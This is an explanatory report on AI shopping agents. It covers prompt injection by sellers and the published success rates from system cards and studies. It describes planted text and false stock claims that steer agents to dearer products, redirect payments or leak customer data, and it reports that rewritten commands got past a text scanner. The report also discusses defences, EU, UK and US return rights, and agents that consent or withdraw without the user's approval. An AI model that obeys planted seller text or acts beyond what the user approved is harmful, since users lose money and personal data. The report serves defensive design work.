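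The attacker may want the agent to buy a €119 pair when an €85 pair would do, or to enlarge the order. The security research group Unit 42 invented a scenario in which a coupon site adds a gift card for the attacker to the user's basket. An attacker can also use planted text to try to redirect the payment to another account or to obtain personal data, such as the user's address or stored payment methods. A spending limit doesn't prevent data theft, because no money has to move.

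### Success rates depend on the number of attempts

Many of the published figures come from developers' system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 includes a test of browser agents in 129 simulated environments, each with an attack that the agent was certain to see. The attacker had ten attempts per environment. These are the results with extended thinking switched on:

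| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments breached, no safeguards | Environments breached, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 |

The safeguards include a detector that inspects what the agent reads and a classifier that blocks dangerous actions. Zero breaches in 129 environments is an excellent result, but it doesn't prove that the true rate is zero. If attacks could breach 2.3% of such environments, a sample of that size would still show none about one time in twenty.

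The security company Gray Swan built another benchmark with the UK and US governments' AI testing bodies and several developers. It grew out of the public contest that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* Its 1,130 attacks aim at irreversible harm, including unintended payments. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Mythos 5 in 2.6% of cases and against Sonnet 5 in 5.9%, the reverse of the models' order in the browser test. An agent provider therefore needs to test a model in the setting where it will shop.

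Opus 5 did best in that comparison, with attackers succeeding 0.2% of the time in one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The rates for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were 3.1% and 20.0%. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time against Meta's Muse Spark and 43.9% against GPT-5.6 Luna. Anthropic ran these tests, but it tested its own models without extra safeguards and the others as their developers offer them, which shouldn't have favoured Claude.

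When Anthropic reported a 1% success rate for an earlier version of its browser agent, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* described even that as a meaningful risk. How meaningful depends on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* = 1% and 100 attempts, that is 63%.

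Some situations fool a model repeatedly and others never do, so real attempts aren't independent. When Opus 5 operated a computer through its screen, 0.54% of attacks succeeded, with 200 attempts per scenario. The formula predicts breaches in 66% of scenarios, but attackers breached one in 14, or 7%. VentureBeat reports that in a similar test earlier in the year, the breach rate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 78.6% by the 200th attempt, and 57.1% with safeguards.

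A dishonest seller can profit without targeting the same user repeatedly. If 10,000 agents read a listing and 0.2% of them follow its hidden instructions, the seller can expect 20 successes, whether or not the attempts are independent. The risk to each user is small, but the seller can keep making money this way until somebody notices the pattern. The agent provider is best placed to notice it because it can compare what its agents read and bought across many users.

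### Tests on shopping agents

The system-card tests mostly involve office work, coding and general browsing. Tests on shopping agents are smaller and their results are worse. In *Whispers of Wealth*, Debi, Zhu and Gupta (2026) asked an AP2 agent running on Gemini 2.5 Flash for outdoor basketball shoes. The agent ranked one product first in all ten trials when its description contained planted instructions, and never without them. In six of the ten, its choice clearly contradicted the user's request, for example on brand. In a separate test, where the attack came from a malicious user typing into the chat rather than from a product description, the agent exposed another customer's data in two of ten trials.

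Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026), in *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision*, ran a much larger study on AP2 version 0.2. They used the protocol's own sample software with Google's small Flash-Lite models, and allowed one attempt per trial:

- Planted text told the agent to look up another customer's payment methods. This worked in 90% of 50 trials.
- Planted text told the agent to corrupt the basket, for example by adding an item, raising a price or redirecting the payment. This worked in 56% of 50 trials.
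- A false statement claimed that the cheaper product was unavailable and that a dearer one had replaced it. The agent switched to the dearer product in 73.3% of 90 trials.

The "one attempt" in each of the first two attacks came after the researchers had refined the wording over three rounds, which raised the first attack's success rate from 32% to 90% and the second's from 14% to 56%. A seller could refine an attack in the same way, since anyone can rent these models.

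The third attack is a lie about stock. It enters through the same text as the others but contains no instruction, so it isn't strictly a prompt injection, and defences that look for commands will miss it. It worked in 23.3% to 73.3% of trials on 17 Google models and 41.1% on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but only 1.2% on Claude Opus 5, which tended to check the claim with the merchant or suggest a third product.

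In all three attacks, the signatures remain valid because the seller's text influences the agent before anybody signs. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues list 48 threats to AP2 version 0.2 in *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) and rate eight as high-risk. They had to build their own test system because they found no complete public AP2 deployment. The AP2 results therefore describe sample software, and a careful developer could build a system that resists these attacks better.

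Laboratory set-ups can also exaggerate the danger. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) points out that earlier studies often showed the model every candidate product at once. In a real shop, a search engine first picks a few products out of thousands, and a listing with planted text may not be among them. But attackers can plant text at several points in the process. In *AgentLAB* (2026), persuasive text in search results and on product pages led an agent to pay $49.99 for a sports shirt after it had seen prices as low as $13.71.

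Completion rates can hide such failures. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a benchmark of web agents, includes a malicious review that recommends a particular alternative product. If the agent buys that product, the benchmark counts the attack as successful but doesn't count the purchase by itself as a failure to complete the task. An agent provider's statistics could also show such a purchase as completed, because the agent found a product, paid for it and got an order number.

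### Attacks on live websites

Planted instructions are already on the open web, as Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* reports. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* describes separate searches by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Some of the instructions they found were harmless, such as a request that AI agents write like a bird. Others were meant to manipulate search results, steal access keys or make agents delete files. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* lists stock phrases that recur in Forcepoint's examples. Stock phrases are easy to filter out, so the attackers who reuse them probably haven't yet needed to try harder.

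The cases closest to shopping involve payments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* reports two campaigns that the security company Zscaler documented by July 2026. One site posed as software documentation and the other as a cryptocurrency service. The attackers pushed both sites up the search rankings so agents would find them.

The requested payments were small. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that sums of $1 to $5 may be meant to stay below fraud alerts and agents' spending limits. The attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none matched the amount the site requested, so there is no sign that the trick worked.

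Attackers are clearly trying to manipulate shopping agents with planted text, and researchers can make the agents fail in the laboratory, but there is much less public evidence that users have lost money to such text in ordinary shops. So few purchases go through agents that attackers have had little to gain. Victims may also never find out, since a user whose agent bought the more expensive shoes has no reason to suspect the listing.

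### Training and filters

Training is the most valuable defence because it works wherever the agent reads. When Louck and colleagues planted explicit commands to promote a product, recent Claude Opus models followed them in 3.3% to 4.4% of scenarios, while two of xAI's Grok models did so in 52.2% and 58.9%. But a model that ignores commands may still act on false claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the command in 7 of 90 scenarios and acted on a false claim in 9 of 32, though the comparison is rough because the scenarios differed.

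Users can't tell how well a model resists hidden instructions by who made it. In a comparison of eight models, Google's open model Gemma 4 leaked another customer's payment details in 5% of trials, while Google's Flash-Lite model did so in 95%. The agent provider has to test the exact model it uses and retest it after every update.

Filters scan for planted instructions before the model acts on them. Microsoft uses one called Prompt Shields alongside "spotlighting", which marks untrusted text so the model can distinguish it more easily. But attackers can adapt to filters. Louck and colleagues had two AI models repeatedly rewrite planted commands to get them past a text scanner. This worked 79% of the time for commands targeting the basket and 17% for those targeting payment details.

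The same scanner wrongly flagged 12% of harmless content in a stress test. At that rate, a household with 200 orders a year would get 24 false alarms and soon stop reading them.

A filter also has to cover the web pages an agent fetches, because purchasing agents get nearly all their seller text that way. Google's consumer assistant rejected a false product claim in all eight trials when the researchers pasted it into the chat. When the assistant fetched a web page containing such a claim, it recommended the more expensive product in 7 to 12 of 12 trials, depending on the wording.

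### Separating reading from paying

A safer design limits the damage when the model is misled by planted text. It splits the agent into a part that reads the seller's pages but can't pay or send messages, and a part that can pay but never sees the pages. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) lets the reading part pass on only restricted kinds of data. For the running shoes, it might return a price of €115.50, a "yes" for size 43 and a return period of 30 days. A hidden command can't fit into a number or a yes-or-no answer. The paper tests the approach on a shopping agent in a simulated store of about 1.2 million products, where a malicious reviewer tries to stop the agent from buying the right one.

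This design can't ensure that the answers are true. A listing can still cause the reading part to report that size 43 is in stock when it isn't. The agent also loses whatever doesn't fit the permitted forms, such as a reviewer's remark that the shoes run narrow. Louck and colleagues report that this kind of loss lowers the task completion rate of CaMeL, another system that splits the agent in two, by several percentage points. For a purchase, that seems acceptable, because the agent can ask the user about the cases it can't handle.

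Tracking where data came from gives the paying part more flexibility. Microsoft's FIDES attaches labels to data, and ordinary code uses the labels to decide which actions the agent may take. A shopping agent could use such labels to accept a delivery address only from the user's account and never from a review. It would still have to accept some seller data, since only the merchant can supply the price and the product number. Labels can show that a claim about stock came from the seller, but not whether it is true.

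### Checks on the payee, the basket and the total

To find out how much damage fixed checks prevent, Louck and colleagues applied two of AP2's built-in conditions, a list of allowed payees and a maximum amount, to attacks that had already fooled the agent:

| What the attack changed | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The payee | 634 | The payee list rejected all of them |
| The price, from $349 to $401.35 | 534 | A maximum set at the requested price rejected all of them |
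| An extra item, with the total unchanged | 597 | The maximum accepted all of them |
| The product, for a dearer one | 567 | A tight maximum rejected all of them, but a generous one would not |

The agent's software can catch the extra items by saving the product number and price when it first displays an offer, then refusing any basket that doesn't match. These checks produced no false alarms in the researchers' tests. But AP2's sample agent for confirmed purchases leaves the conditions empty, so a developer who copies it gets no protection from them.

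The leak of payment details needs a separate fix, because it happens before there is a basket to check. The wallet should identify the user from the login and ignore any account name the agent supplies. Louck and colleagues reported the leak through the protocol vendor's bug bounty programme, and the vendor accepted it as a bug of moderate severity.

None of the basket checks stops a false claim that only changes which product the agent picks. They accepted all 68 baskets in which a false claim had led the agent to a more expensive product, because each contained a real product at its listed price. The researchers therefore added a rule to ask the user whenever a cheaper product also meets the request, and it caught all 68. It also interrupted all 16 legitimate requests for a premium product without a stated budget, but none of the eight with one.

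Louck and colleagues conclude that stating a budget removes the extra questions without weakening the protection. This is true only if the budget is tight. With a limit of €120, the rule would let the agent buy the €119 shoes without mentioning the €85 pair. The agent would protect the user better by asking whenever the price difference exceeds some amount, say €15.

### A summary the seller can't alter

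For a confirmed purchase, the approval screen is the last defence. Ordinary code should build it from the signed basket, as AP2's trusted surface does, and show the product, quantity, total, payee and delivery address, but not the seller's free text. Aviv and colleagues warn that the summary on the screen can differ from the data the user signs, and that an attacker could show a decoy while the user approves something else. The screen and the signature must therefore use the same data.

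Even an accurate order summary leaves out the offers the agent turned down, so the approval screen should also list any product the agent rejected because of a seller's claim, such as "€85 pair, discontinued according to this page". The user, or a second lookup on the manufacturer's site, can then check that claim. Autonomous purchases have no approval screen, so they need stricter payee lists and smaller limits.

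Anthropic has pointed out that every web page, advertisement and embedded document is a possible route for an attack, and that a browser agent that goes wrong can do a lot of damage. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder. Opus 5's results suggest that this is a little pessimistic, but agent providers should still assume that some planted text will get through and limit the damage it can do.

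### When the agent suspects an injection

The agent should stop at once. It shouldn't click, log in, send messages or try to judge whether the planted text has merit. Ordinary code should also freeze payments, because a model that has read the text may already be following its instructions. The code should then check for signed orders or payment tokens from the same session, cancel whatever it can and find out whether any payment has gone through.

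Next, the user needs a short message from outside the affected session. It could read, "I stopped before paying. A review on this shop's page tells AI assistants to send the money to a different account. You haven't been charged. Should I try another shop?" If a payment went through, the message should open with that and give the amount and the payee. It should describe the planted text without reproducing its links, which the user might click. It shouldn't accuse the merchant, since a competitor may have written the review or the alarm may be false.

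If the user wants to continue, the agent should start a new session from the original request, without the suspicious page or any notes from it. Retrying in the old session would feed the same text back to the model. If the user is away, the agent should wait for an answer, even if the shoes sell out.

The agent provider should keep the page exactly as the model received it, because a screenshot may not show the hidden text and the seller can delete it within minutes. The provider should also record the time, the web address, the basket, any mandates and receipts, and the agent's actions. Aviv and colleagues identify missing records as a separate threat, and note that duties to delete data can destroy evidence needed in a dispute. The provider should therefore set a retention period that covers the time limits for disputes. It should also store the page where no agent with access to payments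 will read it, because the hidden text can still manipulate an agent.

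## Returns and the right to withdraw from an online purchase

In the EU and the UK, a user can usually withdraw from an online purchase without giving a reason, whether the agent misread the request, was misled by a fake award or bought exactly what the user asked for. This helps when a planted review persuades an agent to buy the wrong shoes, because the user may never find out why it chose them. But the right has deadlines and exceptions, and an agent can lose it for the user by ticking a box at the checkout.

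### Fourteen days, usually from delivery

The right comes from Article 9 of the Consumer Rights Directive, formally the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2011/83/EU* (2011). A consumer who buys from a business at a distance has 14 days to withdraw. The starting point depends on the purchase:

- For goods, the period starts when the consumer, or someone the consumer has named, physically receives them. If items from one order arrive separately, the last one counts.
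- For services, it starts when the parties conclude the contract.
- For digital content that doesn't come on a disc or other physical medium, such as an e-book, it also starts with the contract.

The 14-day withdrawal period starts when the last item in an order arrives. If shoes arrive on 4 December and socks from the same order on 9 December, the user can withdraw until 23 December. An agent that counts from the order date will tell the user that time is up when it isn't. The day of arrival doesn't count, and a period that would end on a weekend or public holiday runs until the next working day.

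If a merchant fails to tell the consumer about the right to withdraw, the consumer gets up to 12 extra months to use it. If the merchant sends the notice during those months, the consumer has 14 days from receiving it to withdraw. Pinsent Masons suspects that a notice only the agent has read doesn't count. If so, the user may have more than a year to return the shoes. The merchant can limit this risk by emailing the full notice to the user with the order confirmation.

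The right to withdraw applies only when the seller is a business, so an agent that finds a second-hand jacket on a marketplace should check whether the seller is a private person.

### An €80 jacket, from delivery to refund

Suppose the agent buys a jacket for €80 and chooses express delivery for €12.99, although the shop also offers standard delivery for €4.99. The jacket arrives on 4 December 2026, so the user can withdraw until 18 December. They notify the merchant on 16 December that they are withdrawing. Consumers only have to send the notice by the deadline, but they have to prove that they did.

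The user then has 14 days from the notice, until 30 December, to post the jacket. The merchant normally has to refund the money by the same date. It may wait longer if it has received neither the jacket nor proof of posting, so the agent should forward the postal receipt as soon as the user has one.

The merchant has to refund the price and the cost of its cheapest standard delivery, but not the extra cost of a faster service the consumer chose. The consumer pays the return postage unless the merchant offered to pay it or didn't mention the cost beforehand.

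| | User pays | Merchant refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Jacket | €80.00 | €80.00 |
| Delivery | €12.99 | €4.99 |
| Return postage | €6.50 | Nothing |
| Total | €99.49 | €84.99 |

The user loses €14.50, of which €8 is the supplement for express delivery. At a 4% chance of error, the expected loss is €0.58 with express delivery and €0.26 with standard delivery. Answering a question takes €0.50 worth of the user's time, so the agent should ask before ordering with express delivery but can order with standard delivery without asking.

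The merchant has to refund the consumer through the original means of payment unless the consumer expressly agrees to something else. An agent handling the return therefore shouldn't accept a voucher without asking the consumer first.

The user may handle goods only as much as necessary to see what they are and how they work. Trying a jacket on at home is fine, but if the user wears it on a hike, the merchant can claim compensation for the lost value. The agent can't see what the user does with the jacket, but it can send a message on the day of delivery: "You can return this until 18 December. Please keep the tags on until you've decided."

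### Purchases the user can't undo

Some purchases carry no right of withdrawal, and for others it ends early. These are the exceptions an agent will probably encounter most often:

| Purchase | Can the consumer withdraw? | A mistake the agent might make |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel room, rental car or event ticket for a set date | No | Booking the wrong weekend |
| Flight or train ticket | No | Entering a nickname instead of the passport name |
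| Goods made to the consumer's specifications or clearly personalised | No | Accepting a free engraving |
| Goods that spoil quickly | No | Ordering fish for the wrong day |
| Goods sealed for health or hygiene reasons | Until the consumer unseals them | Not warning the user before they open the earplugs |
| Sealed software, films or music | Until the consumer unseals them | Buying a game for the wrong console |
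| Downloads | Until supply begins, if the consumer agreed to lose the right | Ticking the consent box to finish the checkout |

Courts have had to decide what some of these exceptions cover. In 2019 the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a man could return a mattress after removing its protective film, because a merchant can clean a mattress and sell it again, much as it can with clothes. A year later it ruled that the buyer of a fitted kitchen couldn't withdraw, even though the merchant hadn't started making it. An agent therefore can't assume that it has a few hours to correct a custom order.

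Adding initials makes a product custom-made, but picking a colour from a standard range generally doesn't. Suppose an agent buys a €60 bracelet that the user can return for €6.50. With a 4% chance of error, the expected loss is €0.26. If the agent accepts a free engraving, the user could lose the right to return the bracelet, and with it the full €60, so the expected loss rises to €2.40.

The agent should check whether a product can be returned before buying it, while it can still choose another product or ask the user. It has to check the product itself, because a withdrawal button on the shop's site doesn't show that a particular item is returnable. Lexgo's *New mandatory withdrawal button for B2C webshops* explains that a shop needs the button if it sells anything a consumer can withdraw from, so the button may appear beside products that can't be returned. The agent should also save the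 merchant's return terms in case they change. A mandate won't do either of these things, because AP2's built-in conditions don't cover returns.

Many merchants offer more than the law requires, such as free cancellation of a hotel room until the day before arrival. An agent should consider these offers when it compares options. A room with free cancellation for €104 may be a better purchase than a non-refundable one for €100, especially if the agent had to guess the date.

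### Consent to immediate delivery

Downloads deserve particular care because the agent's click can end the right to withdraw. LawPlayer's *Article 16 of Directive 2011/83/EU* sets out two conditions for this. The consumer must have given prior express consent for supply to begin and acknowledged that this ends the right. For paid content, a later amendment added the condition that the merchant must confirm the consent and acknowledgement.

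In practice, a shop puts a box waiving the right to withdraw next to the order button and won't complete the sale until someone ticks it. An agent trained to finish checkouts will tend to treat the box like any other required field and tick it. If the agent has bought the German edition of a €30 textbook instead of the English one, the user can no longer withdraw from the purchase.

The user could argue that the consent never came from them. If a court agreed, the user would keep the right to withdraw and owe nothing for the textbook, even after reading it. But the same argument is unsettled for the order button, and a merchant would probably resist it. Agent providers should not design products that depend on winning that dispute.

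The safer rule is that an agent never gives this consent without the user's approval. The rule for asking isn't enough, because the expected loss on a €3 song is only €0.12. The agent could therefore tick the box without asking, recording a legal declaration that the user may never have made. Users who find the question annoying could allow immediate delivery in advance for purchases such as songs and e-books under €10. The setting should state plainly that they won't be able to withdraw from those purchases.

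If a consumer asks for a service to start within the 14-day withdrawal period, they can usually still withdraw until the merchant has finished the work, but they pay for the part already done. For example, if an agent books a €200 garden clearance for the next day and the user withdraws when half the work is done, the user could owe €100.

### The withdrawal function, step by step

Until recently, withdrawing often meant finding a form or writing an email. Article 11a of the directive, which Better Regulation's *Exercise of the right of withdrawal from distance contracts* (2023) reproduces, now requires a withdrawal function for contracts concluded through an online interface. It works like this:

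1. The merchant displays a button or link labelled "withdraw from contract here", or something equally clear. It must be prominent, easy to reach and available throughout the withdrawal period.
2. The consumer fills in a short statement with their name, the contract they want to withdraw from and an electronic address for the reply. The merchant can fill in what it already knows and let the consumer confirm it.
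3. The consumer submits the statement with a second button, labelled "confirm withdrawal" or an equally clear phrase.
4. The merchant promptly sends an acknowledgement that the consumer can keep, such as an email. It contains the statement and the date and time of submission.

The consumer meets the deadline by submitting the statement before the period ends. The acknowledgement is valuable because it establishes when the consumer submitted it. If the user withdraws from the €80 jacket purchase at 11 p.m. on 18 December, the merchant can't plausibly claim that the notice came a day late.

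Using the withdrawal button is one of the easier online shopping tasks for an agent that operates web pages, because the form asks for little and the law roughly fixes the button's wording. But a study reported in *Widerrufsbutton?* (Halm, 2026) found no button in almost one in three German shops. On the day the rule took effect across the EU, *Einkauf im Internet* (Moechel, 2026) reported that Austria would implement it only by the end of the year. Belgium was also late, according to Lexgo. EU directives generally bind private companies only through national law, so a shop without the button in a late country may not yet be breaking any rule.

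If the agent cannot find a store's withdrawal button, it should email the store at once to avoid missing the deadline. ECC Finland's *Requirement for online stores to offer a statutory withdrawal function* points out that the law still allows consumers to withdraw by form or email. The email needs to state clearly that the user is withdrawing and identify the order. The agent should keep the sent message and ask for a written acknowledgement.

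Heywood explains in *EU withdrawal buttons required for consumer online contracts from June 19 2026* that merchants outside the EU must also provide the withdrawal function if they target EU consumers. This requirement will be hard to enforce against a small overseas shop, so an agent comparing such a shop with a local one shouldn't treat the legal right to withdraw as equivalent to a refund.

### Withdrawing on the user's behalf

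Article 11a refers to the consumer throughout but does not expressly require the consumer to press the button personally. People have always been able to ask a relative or a lawyer to send a withdrawal notice for them. If the user types "send the jacket back", the agent is only passing on the user's decision, so there is little reason to treat its click differently from the user's own.

It's much less clear what happens when the agent decides alone to withdraw. Permission to buy a jacket doesn't obviously include permission to cancel the purchase, and AP2's mandates cover only purchases and payments. Withdrawal ends the contract, so the user can't simply reverse it. If the jacket was on sale for €80 and now costs €110, buying it again after an unwanted withdrawal costs the user an extra €30 on top of the €14.50. A user who doesn't know about the withdrawal may also keep wearing the jacket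 and miss the deadline for sending it back.

An agent should prepare the withdrawal, show the user what they will get back and wait for approval. If the user doesn't reply, it should remind them at least two days before the deadline. A user could also give a standing instruction for cases where they would almost always want to withdraw, such as when a delivered item is the wrong size.

A merchant has a legitimate interest in checking that a withdrawal request doesn't come from a stranger who guessed the order number. For most orders, the order number together with the email address or a login to the customer's account should be enough proof, because the refund goes back to the original card and an impostor has little to gain. Demanding a signed mandate or a copy of a passport would go well beyond the three pieces of information in Article 11a, and a court might see it as an unlawful obstacle.

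National law could still complicate withdrawal through an agent. German civil law, for example, lets the recipient of a one-sided declaration promptly reject it if a representative makes it without producing a written authorisation. That rule shouldn't apply to software that merely transmits the user's own statement, but the difference is hard for a merchant to see. The simplest precaution is to write the notice in the user's name and have the acknowledgement sent to the user's email address.

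Sending the withdrawal confirmation to the user's own email address protects them against the agent's mistakes, since they will at least learn of a withdrawal they didn't want. The agent should take the return address from the merchant's original terms, because an attacker who knows about the order could email the agent a different address and receive the returned goods.

### Orders without a page, and the withdrawal API

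The right of withdrawal still applies to an order that an agent sends through a protocol. It is unsettled whether the merchant must also provide the withdrawal function when there is no web page to put a button on, and if so, in what form.

The wording of Article 11a leaves it unclear whether a protocol connection counts as an online interface. The EU's Digital Services Act defines an online interface as "any software", including websites and apps, and a protocol connection could qualify if courts used that definition for Article 11a. But the article also requires an "easily legible" label and a prominent display, which make no sense in a message between two computers.

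The Council of the EU (2023) wanted the rule to make withdrawing from a contract no more burdensome than entering it. ECC Finland adds that consumers must be able to withdraw directly where they concluded the contract. If a user buys a jacket with one tap in a chat, having to visit an unfamiliar website and look for an order number to withdraw doesn't meet that standard.

Busch's "withdrawal API" would fill this gap. An API is a defined way for one program to send requests to another. In the simplest version, the agent's system would send the user's name, the order number and an email address. The merchant's system would return a dated acknowledgement, the amount of the refund and instructions for the return. All of this corresponds to what Article 11a already requires, so legislators wouldn't have to invent a new procedure.

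An email is legally enough to withdraw from a purchase, but it may sit unread in a support inbox, and the user receives no proof of when it arrived. Merchants that can confirm an order within a second can also send confirmation that they received a withdrawal.

The cost to small shops is a better objection. In its complaint about the Digital Fairness Act proposal, SMEunited, which represents small businesses, said that overlapping new requirements create legal uncertainty and compliance costs. A shop with 20 orders a week can't reasonably build separate withdrawal systems for OpenAI, Google and each new provider. But most such shops use software from a larger company, which could add the feature once for all of them. The law could also limit the duty to merchants that accept orders by protocol, since they already have the necessary connection.

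The two buttons also give the consumer a chance to notice that they are about to cancel the wrong order, and an API removes that chance. An agent using one could, within seconds, mistakenly cancel everything the user bought that week. The agent provider should therefore keep the second step on its own screen, showing the merchant's name, the items and the expected refund.

It would be enough for the law to require that anyone who can order by machine can also withdraw by machine, with the same information and acknowledgement as on a website. The law shouldn't prescribe a message format, because the protocols are still changing. According to Parltrack, the Commission has to report on the withdrawal function by 31 July 2030, which would be a natural time to review the question, but agent providers and merchants could agree on a basic message long before then.

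### UK and US rules

The UK's Consumer Contracts Regulations 2013 are based on the same directive, so most of the jacket example applies there too. The consumer has 14 days from delivery to withdraw, gets the cost of standard delivery back and generally pays for the return. The main exceptions are also the same. For goods the consumer sends back, however, the UK merchant's 14 days to refund start when it receives the goods or, if earlier, proof of posting. If the user posts the jacket on 30 December and sends proof that day, the merchant has until 13 January to refund the user.

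The UK has no equivalent of Article 11a, which the EU adopted after the UK had left. An agent dealing with a British shop that sells only in the UK should therefore expect to withdraw by form or email. A British shop that targets customers in Ireland or France must give those customers the withdrawal button.

In the US, no federal law gives consumers a general right to return an online purchase. The Federal Trade Commission's "cooling-off rule" gives buyers three days to cancel certain sales made at places such as their home or a hotel, but it doesn't cover online orders. If the €80 jacket were bought from a US shop, the shop's policy would decide whether the buyer got a refund, store credit or nothing. Some states require shops to disclose restrictive policies, but that doesn't help the buyer much if only an agent reads the disclosure.

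The agent should compare shops' return policies as well as their prices from the start. Suppose one shop sells a jacket for $80 as a final sale and another charges $84 with free returns. If there is a 4% chance that the purchase is a mistake, the expected loss at the first shop is $3.20, so the cheaper jacket is still slightly better value. At 6%, the expected loss is $4.80 and the second shop is better value. The agent should assume a much higher chance for users who often dislike how clothes fit.

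American buyers have federal protection when a merchant doesn't ship on time. The Mail, Internet, or Telephone Order Merchandise Rule requires merchants to have a reasonable basis for the shipping date they promise. If a merchant promises no date, the limit is normally 30 days. A merchant that can't ship in time must let the buyer choose between waiting and cancelling for a full refund.

An agent can easily cause the user to miss this choice. If the merchant announces a first delay of 30 days or less and the buyer doesn't reply, the merchant may treat the silence as agreement to the delay. If the notice goes to an address only the agent uses, or the agent files it under "delivery updates", the user could be committed to waiting for a birthday present that will arrive three weeks late. The agent should forward every delay notice immediately and state the user's deadline for replying.

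### What the simplification directive might change

On the same day as the Digital Fairness Act, the Commission proposed a directive to simplify consumer protection rules, COM(2026) 1110. It would amend the ePrivacy Directive and the Consumer Rights Directive, which contains the right of withdrawal. The Commission describes the changes to the consumer rules as targeted amendments that reduce traders' administrative burdens while maintaining consumer protection.

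Before the proposal, the Commission was considering changing the right to withdraw from digital subscriptions. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* describes this as "rebalancing" the right for services such as audio and video streaming. Streaming doesn't fit well under the rules for either downloads or services. PC Games' *Streaming-Abos vor großer Änderung* (2026) reported in July that a streaming subscription counts as a digital service and so carries a right of withdrawal. Watching the first film doesn't end that right the way starting a download can.

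Someone could take out a €15 monthly subscription, watch a whole series over three days and withdraw. If the provider could charge only for the time used, it would receive €1.50. Few people would bother, but an agent could do this with a different service every weekend. There is a good case for preventing this, but removing the right to withdraw entirely would be a mistake, because agents may also sign users up for services they never watch. A fairer rule could let the provider charge for what the user watched.

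Retail-News' *Händlerbund fordert 7-Tage-Widerrufsfrist im Onlinehandel* (2026) reports that on 1 December the German traders' association Händlerbund called for a seven-day withdrawal period and flat-rate deductions for lost value. It also wants new rules on refunding delivery costs and on who bears the risk when a returned parcel is lost. The association is still asking for these changes after the proposal, which suggests that it didn't get them.

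Under a seven-day rule, the user would have to decide about the jacket by 11 December. An agent can send the withdrawal notice in seconds, but this saves little time because somebody still has to be at home to try the jacket on. A flat deduction of 10% would spare merchants many arguments about worn clothes, but it would also charge customers who had handled the goods carefully. It would cost the user €8 even if the jacket never left its bag.

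In 2018 the Commission made a similar proposal, to end the right to withdraw for goods that consumers had used more than necessary. BEUC's *Reforming EU consumer law* (2018) pointed out that EU law lets people try out what they order online before deciding whether to keep it, and the final law left out the restriction. The existing rules still apply, because Parliament and the Council have to agree on the new directive and the member states then have to write it into national law. Some member states took too long to do this for the withdrawal button.

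### Agents that order three and keep one

Many people order clothes in several sizes and return the ones that don't fit. An agent could do the same for every purchase. If it can't predict which of three jackets the user would like, it could order all three, which would cost the user almost nothing if returns are free.

The rule for when to ask the user makes this worse, because it counts only the user's losses. Suppose each returned jacket costs the merchant €10 for transport, inspection and repacking. If an agent orders three and returns two, the merchant loses €20, while asking the user first would have taken €0.50 worth of their time. An agent that minimises its user's costs will still order all three. If many agents do so, merchants will raise prices or stop offering free returns, and people who rarely return anything will pay as well.

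Agents could also return things for reasons other than fit, such as a price drop. If the €80 jacket gets cheaper within the 14 days, an agent could withdraw and buy it again. With standard delivery for the new order, this saves money if the price falls by more than the €6.50 return postage, because the express supplement is lost either way. With free returns, a drop of one cent is enough. In a related case, a man withdrew from a mattress purchase because the shop wouldn't match a competitor's price. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled in 2016 that he hadn't abused his right, since the law doesn't require a reason.

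A shop could avoid an unnecessary return by refunding the price difference. It might lose €7 on the jacket, but it would save the €10 cost of the return. Agents should request a price adjustment before they threaten to withdraw, and merchants would benefit from accepting these requests automatically.

EU law lets merchants charge return postage and claim compensation for real wear, but not add a handling fee when a customer withdraws from a purchase. Merchants can usually refuse future orders from a customer who sends nearly everything back. In 2024 the fashion retailer ASOS began deducting £3.95 from the refunds of frequent returners in the UK unless they kept at least £40 of their order. This kind of charge targets frequent returns better than shortening the return period for everyone, but an agent that often buys the wrong items could expose its user to the charge without their knowledge.

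Blocking all agents would be a cruder response, and it would shut out agents that reduce returns by checking measurements before they buy. There are few public figures on how often agents' purchases are returned, and a good agent may return less than an impatient human. Merchants can help by putting exact measurements in their product feeds, since an agent can't judge fit well from a size label alone.

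Agent providers should require the user's approval before an agent orders alternatives it expects to return. Spending limits also help, but they should count the full price of every item until its refund arrives. Three jackets at €80 each would therefore use €240 of the budget. Otherwise, an agent with a limit of €300 a month could have several times that amount tied up in pending refunds.

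## Subscriptions, free trials and cancellation

A subscription keeps charging until somebody ends it, whereas the purchase of a jacket is over once the user returns it and gets the refund. An agent can also start a subscription while buying something else.

### One approval, eleven payments

Suppose a user asks a purchasing agent for a particular coffee grinder at the lowest price. On 5 December 2026 the agent finds it for €60 at a shop that takes €10 off for members. Membership is free for the first month and then costs €9.99 a month. If the agent only tries to minimise today's total, it will join, because the grinder then costs €50.

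If nobody cancels, the shop charges the card on the 5th of every month from January. In the first year it collects

11 × €9.99 = €109.89.

After the €10 discount, the user is €99.89 worse off, so the €60 grinder has really cost €159.89.

The loss depends on how soon the user notices. The first payment uses up all but one cent of the discount. After three payments the user has lost €19.97, and after six €49.94. For a user who will either cancel in time or forget for the whole year, joining is worthwhile only if the chance of forgetting is below 10 / 109.89, or 9.1%.

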